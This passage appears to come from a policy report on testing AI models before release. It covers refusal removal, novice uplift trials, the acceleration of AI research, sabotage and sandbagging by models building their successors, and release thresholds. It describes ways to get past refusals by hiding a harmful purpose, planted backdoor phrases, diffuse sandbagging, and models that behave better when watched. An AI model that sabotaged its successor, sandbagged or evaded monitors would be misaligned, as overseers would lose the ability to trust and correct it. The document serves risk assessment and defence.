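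A more relevant test would give the agent an official open-weight model and two tasks. The first is to remove the model's refusals while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. The second is to raise the model's score on a proxy evaluation for a dangerous skill. Testers can compare the results with those of the developer's malicious fine-tuning team. If the human team raised the proxy score by 10 points and the agent raised it by 6, the agent achieved 60% of the team's gain.

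One existing result is relevant to the second job. Du and colleagues ran RSI-Master on 13 further benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, the question set from the data-filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues. RSI-Master improved on the base model's score on all 13, so an agent system has already raised a small model's score on a proxy for hazardous knowledge without a person directing the training. However, the base model's score may have started low partly because it answered in the wrong format. A tester should repeat the experiment from an official version, which can already answer such questions in the right format.

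### Comparing novices with and without the agent

An agent's score when it works alone doesn't measure how much it would help a novice. A novice might ask for the wrong thing or fail to notice that the training has gone wrong, but could also supply judgement that the agent lacks. A controlled trial would measure the help directly.

The testers recruit people who are comfortable with computers but have never trained a model, and assign them at random to two groups. Everyone gets the same open-weight model, chips and deadline. One group can use the internet and any existing tools, including older agents, while the other can also use the new agent. Participants hand in a modified model, and a separate team scores it on tests the participants have never seen. The difference between the groups' scores shows how much the new agent adds to existing tools.

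If participants could download a model already altered not to refuse, both groups would succeed and the trial would show no difference. The task should therefore involve a newly released model, or a skill that no public version has. Most participants can work on a harmless stand-in, such as the medical knowledge Rathi and Radford used in their filtering experiments. A smaller, secured trial can then check whether the result holds for proxies of dangerous skills.

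The main result should be the share of participants whose model passes a score fixed in advance and keeps its general ability. An average could hide a few highly successful people, who are the ones that matter most. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the agent, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 50%, the trial needs about 36 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes nearly 200 per group. Ten hours on a chip for each of the 72 people in the smaller trial would cost about $2,200, so most of the expense would be recruiting and supervising them.

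The result would be easier to interpret if the developer also tested the new agent alone and experts without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of novices succeed without the agent and 40% with it, while the agent alone succeeds in 45% of attempts and experts without it succeed 70% of the time. These results would mean that the novices contributed little, so the developer could test its next model mainly by running it alone, which is far cheaper. The agent would also have removed only part of the experts' advantage over novices.

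PostTrainBench, AutoTrainess and RSI-Master do not include this comparison. The closest is a small experiment in which Du and colleagues had a human expert advise RSI-Master partway through a run on competition maths. The best score rose from 23.3% to 26.7%, or one more question out of 30, while the score in the run without advice did not change. A single pair of runs is very weak evidence, and we can't infer from an expert's advice what a novice could do.

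Cheating by the agent would affect novices more than experts. If the agent had trained the model on a public test, a novice might believe that the model was highly capable when it had only memorised the answers. The unseen tests would reveal this. Testers could also ask participants to predict their model's score, because an attacker who can't tell whether a model works is less likely to use it successfully.

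### Measuring refusals separately

PostTrainBench's tasks are harmless, so its scores show what agents can do when they have no reason to refuse. A hosted agent might refuse to train a model for weapons work. Testers should measure ability with a helpful-only version of the agent, then measure refusals with the version and safeguards that customers will get.

Some requests should state the harmful purpose. Others should ask for the same job without giving the purpose, for example by asking the agent to reduce refusals or improve a benchmark score. A third set should split the job into routine tasks, such as cleaning a dataset, fixing a training script and running an evaluation. Each request needs a harmless counterpart that uses similar code, so that testers can measure how often the agent refuses legitimate research.

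A single refusal rate can be misleading. Suppose the agent succeeds at 60% of the jobs it accepts, refuses 90% of openly harmful requests and refuses 10% of disguised ones. An attacker would then succeed 6% of the time by stating the purpose and 54% of the time by disguising it. Testers should also record when the agent refuses, since a refusal after it has written a working training script leaves the user with much of what they wanted. The run in which an agent forgot the restriction on the OpenAI key is a reason to test refusals over many hours as well as at the start.

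An agent could also accept a job and deliberately do it badly (sandbagging). Rank and colleagues cite Gasteiger and colleagues, who showed that simple monitoring can fail to detect this in machine-learning experiments. Rank and colleagues propose testing whether agents would follow instructions to do harm while training a model, such as hiding a backdoor in it.

Refusals by a hosted agent matter less if an open-weight agent can do the same work. Du and colleagues ran RSI-Master on the open-weight Kimi K3 and published the code, so someone could remove the model's refusals and run the whole system on rented chips. Kimi K3 also did the WMDP-Bio job, which looks like ordinary research when someone presents it as improving a benchmark score.

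Closed agents may still be much better at this work. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest puzzle test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, compared with 5.8% for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.4% for Muse Spark Open, both open-weight models. Puzzle scores are weak evidence of how well an agent can train a model, so testers should give the same modification tasks to the best open-weight agent. If the open-weight agent succeeds at 50% of them and the hosted agent would succeed at 60%, an attacker's chance of success would fall by only 10 percentage points if the hosted agent refused every request.

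## Testing whether the model could help create a new frontier model

In PostTrainBench, agents had one chip and ten hours to improve an existing small model. Building a new frontier model takes a large research staff months of work and thousands of chips. The second half of SB 1047's point (E), on creating another covered model, concerned this larger task.

### Labour, chips and money

Building a frontier model takes engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up computing infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers choose which ideas to try, design experiments and interpret the results. AI already does much of the engineering at some companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025.

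A model can't supply chips, electricity or money. Anthropic writes that the trend points to an AI system that could develop its own successor, but only "given enough compute". Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends $300 million on computing and $100 million on staff to build a model. An AI that did all the staff's work for free would reduce the total to $300 million, which a group with $1 million still couldn't afford.

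The groups that could use the model this way are therefore mainly companies and governments that already have the chips, especially the model's own developer, which can use it before anyone else. That makes one part of the testing easier than in a weapons test, where testers have to imitate attackers who may work harder than they do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so the company can use its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models can do.

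Faster research could eventually help smaller groups too, by making training cheaper. At the rates used earlier, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together divide the cost of reaching a given level of ability by 4.2 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in about 19 months. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the same drop would take about 11 months. Smaller groups would benefit from this speedup only if the new methods leaked or someone else rediscovered them. By then a model of that ability would no longer be at the frontier, but it could still be dangerous.

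### Where three developers set their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define a point at which AI's contribution to AI research calls for stronger safeguards.

| Developer | Threshold for speeding up research | Threshold for automating it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
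| Anthropic | AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

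OpenAI's levels come from the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. They may change, because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Meeting either of Anthropic's two conditions crosses its threshold.

Doubling the speed of a company's progress would meet Anthropic's first condition, but OpenAI's time-based test for Critical requires progress to be five times as fast. Google gives no number for "substantially", so it has to decide for itself when it has reached its threshold.

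Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. In its example, a company normally triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, it would make an 81-fold gain in one year.

Doubling researchers' output would not be enough to meet the threshold. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their usual pace, to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms improved at only twice their usual pace, the overall gain would be 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal rate of progress. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026, explaining that readers could have taken the earlier version to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

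The companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed these thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. It also criticises OpenAI for defining a superhuman research scientist too vaguely to distinguish one from current models that are superhuman at narrow tasks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, similarly criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement.

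### Testing a model before it has done any research

A threshold based on the speed of progress has a serious weakness, because the speed-up from a new model appears only after staff have used it for months. Testers need a way to estimate the model's contribution beforehand.

Testers can start by giving the model research tasks. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, in which the model gets suitable scaffolds and extra computing time. It also sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the level of concern before the next full assessment. But task tests soon become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

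Longer tasks are harder to saturate and harder to grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from researchers who had already studied them. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can be a capable engineer well before it is a reliable researcher, so testers should grade engineering and research separately.

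Developers also publish their own accounts of how much work their models do. In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even an accurate share would be weak evidence of how much Claude sped up the work, because a model can lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly.

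A controlled trial would give better evidence. The developer could randomly assign real research tasks to staff using either the new model or the previous one, then measure how long each group took to reach a result that independent reviewers accepted. It should separately record the time spent on coding, experiment design, code review and waiting for chips, because even a large amount of time saved on one of these may not shorten the whole project much.

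### The bottleneck calculation

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the overall gain. Let f be the share of the original time that the affected work took, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it instant. The other 60% takes as long as before, so faster coding can make the whole project at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, times as fast.

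Programmers know this rule as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has seen the effect in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint. The eightfold increase in code per engineer therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic improves its models eight times as fast.

The obvious reply is that AI may speed up the other parts too. Once coding takes no time, even a small improvement elsewhere matters a good deal:

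| Speed-up of the other 60% of the work | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67 times |
| 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 times | 8.3 times |

Instant coding plus a 20% improvement in everything else would double the pace. Time spent waiting for chips is harder to reduce. If experiments take up 20% of the original time and AI can't shorten them, the whole project can go at most five times as fast.

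The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If code takes almost no effort to write, researchers might run more small experiments to find out which large ones should get the chips. The project would then gain more than the formula predicts. Researchers might also write a lot of code that adds nothing, and measures of output would then overstate the gain.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

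The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed employees and examined data on training, computing and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

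The two ends of that range lead to very different gains. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a year at 1.3 times the normal rate would bring a 17-fold gain, and a year at 3 times the normal rate would bring a 729-fold gain.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's models had improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

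Staff reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, since the answers came from informal polls and a more productive individual doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Still, both figures could be true under the bottleneck formula. If work that took 55% of the time became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the whole would go about twice as fast.

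METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder kinds of work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less established source, reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4.

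Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

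Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate considerably, from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 report, to about 1.9. In his commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Outsiders who wait for public releases will therefore notice an acceleration late.

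### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the speed. On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that none of its current models had crossed the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to the Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, Anthropic also admitted in the same filing that it had failed to identify significant accelerations before they happened and might fail again.

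METR published its findings three days later. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from these findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic had said in its filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

The policy's wording partly favours Cotra, because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, and requires only that automation be a plausible cause of much of it. But Anthropic has to compare the new rate with the fastest progress it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. METR's comparison period ended in October 2025, when AI coding tools were already in use, and METR's confidence interval extends well below 2.

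The evidence is inconclusive, but 1.9 is too close to the threshold of 2 for a developer to assume the model is safely below it. A model that scored this close to the level of concern in a weapons test, with this much uncertainty, would have no safety margin. The developer should prepare the stronger safeguards while it continues to measure.

METR took a similar view of Anthropic's earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covering February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

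Such disputes would be easier to resolve if every company used the same measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, the measure of prediction used in the Evo 2 study, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity doesn't saturate as quickly as a set of questions. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

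### How faster development could lead to critical harm

Building models faster could cause harm indirectly, because dangerous abilities in biology or hacking could arrive before hospitals, software companies and governments have prepared for them. Cheaper methods could also let more groups build models with those abilities, including groups that do little testing.

The developer's own testers would also have less time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every month or two. The EU Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so testing one model could take up much of the time before the next one was finished. Reproducing the malicious fine-tuning that a well-funded attacker might do over several months would take longer than the gap between models.

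Developers can gain time by slowing down. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. InfoCom reports that Anthropic decided to delay pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. Each company has a commercial reason to keep such pauses short, and OpenAI said it often made these decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

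Using AI to build AI can also pass flaws from one model to the next. A model might write faulty training data, choose a reward that encourages deception, or overlook a safety problem that a person would have noticed. Subliminal learning could also pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data. All of this can happen by accident, and the flawed successor may then help build another model.

### Testing for deliberate tampering

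A model could also tamper with its successor on purpose. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems inside major AI companies that have the opportunity to manipulate the training of later models and the evidence used to assess their safety. The company asks whether such sabotage could irreversibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.

Anthropic's published estimates of this kind of risk have risen but remain low. In 2025 it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

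The August rating rests on two main arguments. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in every setting. It also argues that monitoring, code review and restricted computing environments would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some settings. It rates prevention as only "somewhat likely" for undetected misalignment present in every setting, so the conclusion relies on that problem being absent.

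Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment is absent: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. It says some of these make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could still be strong evidence if they don't all fail for the same reason.

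Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it 0.8% of the time if the checks were independent, but 30% of the time if they always failed for the same reason. One such reason might be that the model recognises when it is being tested, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment.

Testers can't rule out rare tampering by watching a model do ordinary work. If they find no tampering in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But a model that carries out a million tasks while building its successor could still tamper with hundreds of them. The model might also behave better when it suspects someone is watching.

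In a stronger test, one team tells a model to hide a flaw in the data or code for a small training run, such as a phrase that makes the finished model ignore its safeguards. Other staff follow their usual procedures without knowing which runs contain flaws. The developer records how many flaws the code reviewers catch, how many the automated monitors catch, and how many go unnoticed until people test the finished model. Planting flaws of different sizes shows which ones the developer would miss.

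The exercise should cover slightly poor work as well as obvious sabotage. A model that did every safety experiment a little badly could delay the discovery of a problem without taking any single action that looked suspicious. Anthropic calls this diffuse sandbagging and assesses it separately. To detect it, testers can give the model matched tasks in safety research and ordinary engineering and compare the quality of the results.

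People could also tamper with a model. Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable systems call for controls even on employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. A red-team exercise should therefore include a trusted engineer who tries to change the training without approval.

### Assessing the model before staff use it

These risks begin when the company's own staff and agents start using a model, which may be months before its release. The law does little about that period. SB 53 requires a transparency report only once a model goes to a third party. For internal use, it requires descriptions and summaries from large developers, but it doesn't require a model to pass a test before staff use it.

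The companies' policies go further, though they leave gaps. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, but at High it requires them for deployment. Google requires a review before "high-risk" internal use if a model has reached one of its research thresholds. Google says it assesses models throughout development, but it commits in its framework to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, and staff may already be using the model by then.

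Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose research or misalignment risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start when the company itself makes that determination, and an automated research system could do a lot of work in that time.

OpenAI published safeguards for its unreleased models on 18 November 2026. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes separate measures for research, internal deployment and release. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops a task if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and can halt a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an instruction. These controls limit what a model can do during a test, but testers still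 have to try to get past them.

Outsiders can examine how a company uses its AI models internally before a release if the company gives them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Other developers could arrange similar access before they let agents work unsupervised for long periods.

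A sensible schedule would test the model before each increase in its access. The developer would test promising checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) in isolation, then test again before staff use the model, before agents run experiments unattended, and before the model helps to train or evaluate its successor. Each round should use the version and tools that staff will have. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product, so testing the public version could miss what the model can do inside the company.

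## Turning the results into a judgement and a written procedure

Tests of the six pathways produce different kinds of results, such as a capability score, a count of successful attempts or a change in the speed of research, but the developer has to make one decision about releasing the model. That decision depends heavily on what the results are compared with, so the developer should choose the comparison before testing starts.

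### Absolute thresholds and marginal risk

An absolute threshold is a level of ability that the developer treats as unacceptable, regardless of what other models can do. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible.

The best argument for an absolute threshold is that the public faces the total risk, however many companies contributed to it. If several models could each help someone start an epidemic, the public is in danger even if each model was only slightly more capable than the last. A fixed level is also harder for developers to loosen. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers must define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers still choose how much risk to accept,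 but can't adjust their tolerance just before a release if they have fixed the tiers in advance.

The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents no attacks and deprives researchers, small companies and people defending computer systems of a useful tool. Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

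The two approaches can lead to different judgements of the same scores. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test in biology, gpt-oss-120b seemed to add little beyond existing models, but the best results were within five points of human experts' scores, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes.

Critics of using marginal risk to judge releases reply that small increases add up, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that this could lead developers to inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones is "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

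The invented scores below illustrate the problem. The best open-weight model starts at 50, the absolute threshold is 60, and the marginal rule allows a release that scores at most 4 points above the best open-weight model already available.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous release | Rise since the start | Marginal rule | Absolute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 | Release | Release |
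| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6 | Release | Release |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | 9 | Release | Release |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 12 | Release | Block |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 15 | Release | Block |

A defender of the marginal rule can answer that once release 4 is public, blocking release 5 avoids only three points of extra capability. That is true for a single developer that can't influence its rivals. But if all the developers reason this way, they will together pass the threshold, even though each can truthfully say it added little. So the disagreement depends largely on whether rivals would release their models anyway.

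A developer can keep much of the marginal argument and limit the accumulation by measuring every later release against a fixed baseline, the best open-weight model available on a chosen date. The baseline should leave out closed models, because their developers can still withdraw them. If a new model is no more capable than an open-weight model already above the threshold, blocking it would achieve little, and the developer could reasonably make an exception, though it should not do so for a model that is slightly more capable.

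The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly fix the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. As with the similar exclusion in SB 1047, a developer could not qualify by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. But for weapons, the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. If a court agreed, the baseline would rise as more capable open-weight models were released.

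The bill also contains a different standard, under which outside verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. The comparison is difficult because developers can usually describe the benefits in detail, but the probability of a catastrophe may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

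### The EU Code's "similarly safe" comparison

The EU Code allows a third kind of comparison, with a model the developer has good reason to consider safe. Under Appendix 2, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this "safe reference model" must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed a full assessment, with the report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

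A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question;
- no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

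The developer can then skip independent outside evaluation for that risk. Matching a dangerous open-weight model would not qualify, because the reference model must itself be acceptable.

A closed model is a poor reference for an open-weight release. Publishing the weights lets people cause harm in new ways and removes safeguards that the reference had, so the new model would probably fail the first and third conditions even if both models had identical scores. Testers should also compare the two models after the same fine-tuning, since models with equal scores may respond to it differently.

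The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that cause no material increase in risk. Here too, minor gains could add up to a large one if each newly approved model became the reference for the next. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the original reference.

If the reference turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That may work for a hosted model, but people could be modifying downloaded weights throughout those six months.

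### What a run of failures can show

Many of these tests end in success or failure, and testers may never see a success. That doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

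After 30 failures in 30 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, according to the statistical rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Reducing that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. A single success in 30 attempts raises the limit to about 15%.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent. Thirty attempts that all use the same faulty script will fail for the same reason, so they provide little more evidence than one attempt. The result also applies only to the methods and tasks that the testers tried, so a better scaffold could have a much higher success rate.

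Testers also have to fix the number of attempts in advance and count them all. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, and a team restarts the count whenever it sees a success, perhaps because it blames a bug. Any given 30 attempts have about a 4% chance of all failing, so a team that keeps restarting will eventually record 30 failures in a row.

### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new language model. The developer uses a proxy evaluation, scored from 0 to 100, to measure how much the model helps with biological weapons, and has set the level of concern at 60. It requires a safety margin of 8 points to cover test error and later improvements, so it will not release the model if any score is above 52. With its refusals removed but no other enhancement, the model scores 44.

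| Pathway | Adversary | Test | Result | Margin | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the released weights | Funded group with €1 million and several months | Malicious fine-tuning; best of 40 settings | 51 | 9 points below 60 | Medium: few specialist examples | Pass |
| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | Customer | None: the customer could fine-tune the public weights instead | None | None | None | Excluded while the weights are due to be public |
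| Tools, scaffolds and computing time | Funded group | Strong scaffolds, at up to 100 times the normal computing time | 50 and still rising | 10 points at most | Low: no ceiling found | Extend the test |
| Training another model on the outputs | Person with a small open-weight model that never refuses | Student trained on 10,000 outputs | 41, or 39 with the best existing open-weight teacher | 19 points below 60 | Medium: one student model | Pass |
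| Using the model as the engineer | Novice | The model, as an agent, fine-tunes a copy of itself to score at least 49 | 0 successes in 30 attempts | None: the true rate could be 10%, and the limit is 3% | Low: too few attempts | Run 70 more attempts |
| Helping to build a successor | The developer's own staff | Randomised trial on research tasks | 1.2 times as fast (range 1.0 to 1.5) | 0.5 between the top of the range and the limit of 2 | Medium: short tasks | Pass; repeat before wider internal use |
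| Fine-tuning and scaffolds together | Funded group | The best fine-tuned version in the best scaffold | 57 | 3 points below 60 | Medium | Block |

No individual pathway scores above 52, but the combination does, because fine-tuning added 7 points, the scaffold added 6, and in this case the two together added the full 13.

The developer also tests two other open-weight models, with the same fine-tuning data and scaffolds. The best one now available scores 55. The best one available at the start of the year, which the developer had named as its fixed baseline, scores 49. If the developer's marginal rule allows an increase of up to 3 points, the verdict depends on which rule it applies:

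| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold without a margin | 57 is below 60 | Release |
| Absolute threshold with an 8-point margin | 57 is above 52 | Block |
| Marginal risk against the best current open-weight model | 2 points above 55 | Release |
| Marginal risk against the fixed baseline | 8 points above 49 | Block |

Someone who chose the rule after seeing the scores could justify either decision. This developer had committed to the absolute threshold with a margin, so it does not publish the weights. The existing model, which scored 55, would also have failed that rule, but the new model is even more capable, so it doesn't qualify for an exception.

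A developer that withholds the weights can still offer access to the model. Tse and colleagues sort releases into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for a full open-weight release, even allowing for malicious modification. In the yellow zone, the developer can release the model in stages, give vetted researchers access, or host it while it continues to evaluate the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The invented model would probably fall into the yellow zone. If the developer hosts it and offers fine-tuning, the developer will need to run the hosted fine-tuning test that it left out.

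### Why the pathways have to be judged together

Six pathways form 15 pairs, and testing every pair thoroughly would be expensive. Testers can begin with pairs in which one pathway supplies something the other lacks, such as skill, data or computing time. For example, distillation can supply the data an attacker needs to undo a data filter by fine-tuning, so the developer should repeat the fine-tuning attack with data from the strongest teacher model available.

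A low success rate on one pathway can also make another much more dangerous. Suppose 20 people who want to misuse the invented model can already fine-tune it, and another 2,000 would like to but lack the skill. The developer runs the 70 extra attempts, and the agent succeeds twice in 100. Because the true rate could still be about 6%, the agent does not meet the 3% limit. Even at a true rate of 2%, if each novice made ten independent attempts, about 18%, or roughly 370 people, would succeed at least once.

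Together, the fine-tuning and agent tests imply that the number of people able to make the modified model could rise from 20 to about 390. Either result alone might make the risk seem small, because the fine-tuning test suggests that very few people could carry out the attack, and the agent test had a success rate of only 2%.

The modified model could also reach people who can't make it themselves. If each person who made it had a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one did would rise from 18% with 20 people to 98% with 390.

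### What to put in the written procedure

The developer should write the procedure before it sees any results. The table gives the main parts, with entries for the invented release.

| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | What the team will test, what it will leave out, and why | Leave out hosted fine-tuning because the weights will be public; restore it if that plan changes |
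| Adversary | The skill, data, money and time to imitate on each pathway | Three machine-learning engineers, two biologists, €1 million and four months |
| Stopping rule | When the team may stop looking for a better attack | When the budget runs out, or after ten new settings across at least three methods add less than 1 point in total |
| Comparison models | The exact versions, and how the team will test them | The best open-weight models on 1 January and on the test date, with the same fine-tuning and scaffolds |
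| Results that block release | The limits, and who can change them | Any score above 52, alone or in combination; the board can change this only before a test starts |
| Records | Everything an outsider needs to repeat the work | Code, data, settings and transcripts of every run, including failures |
| Outside review | Who will review the work, with what access, and what they may publish | Two independent organisations with the helpful-only weights, free to publish their conclusions |

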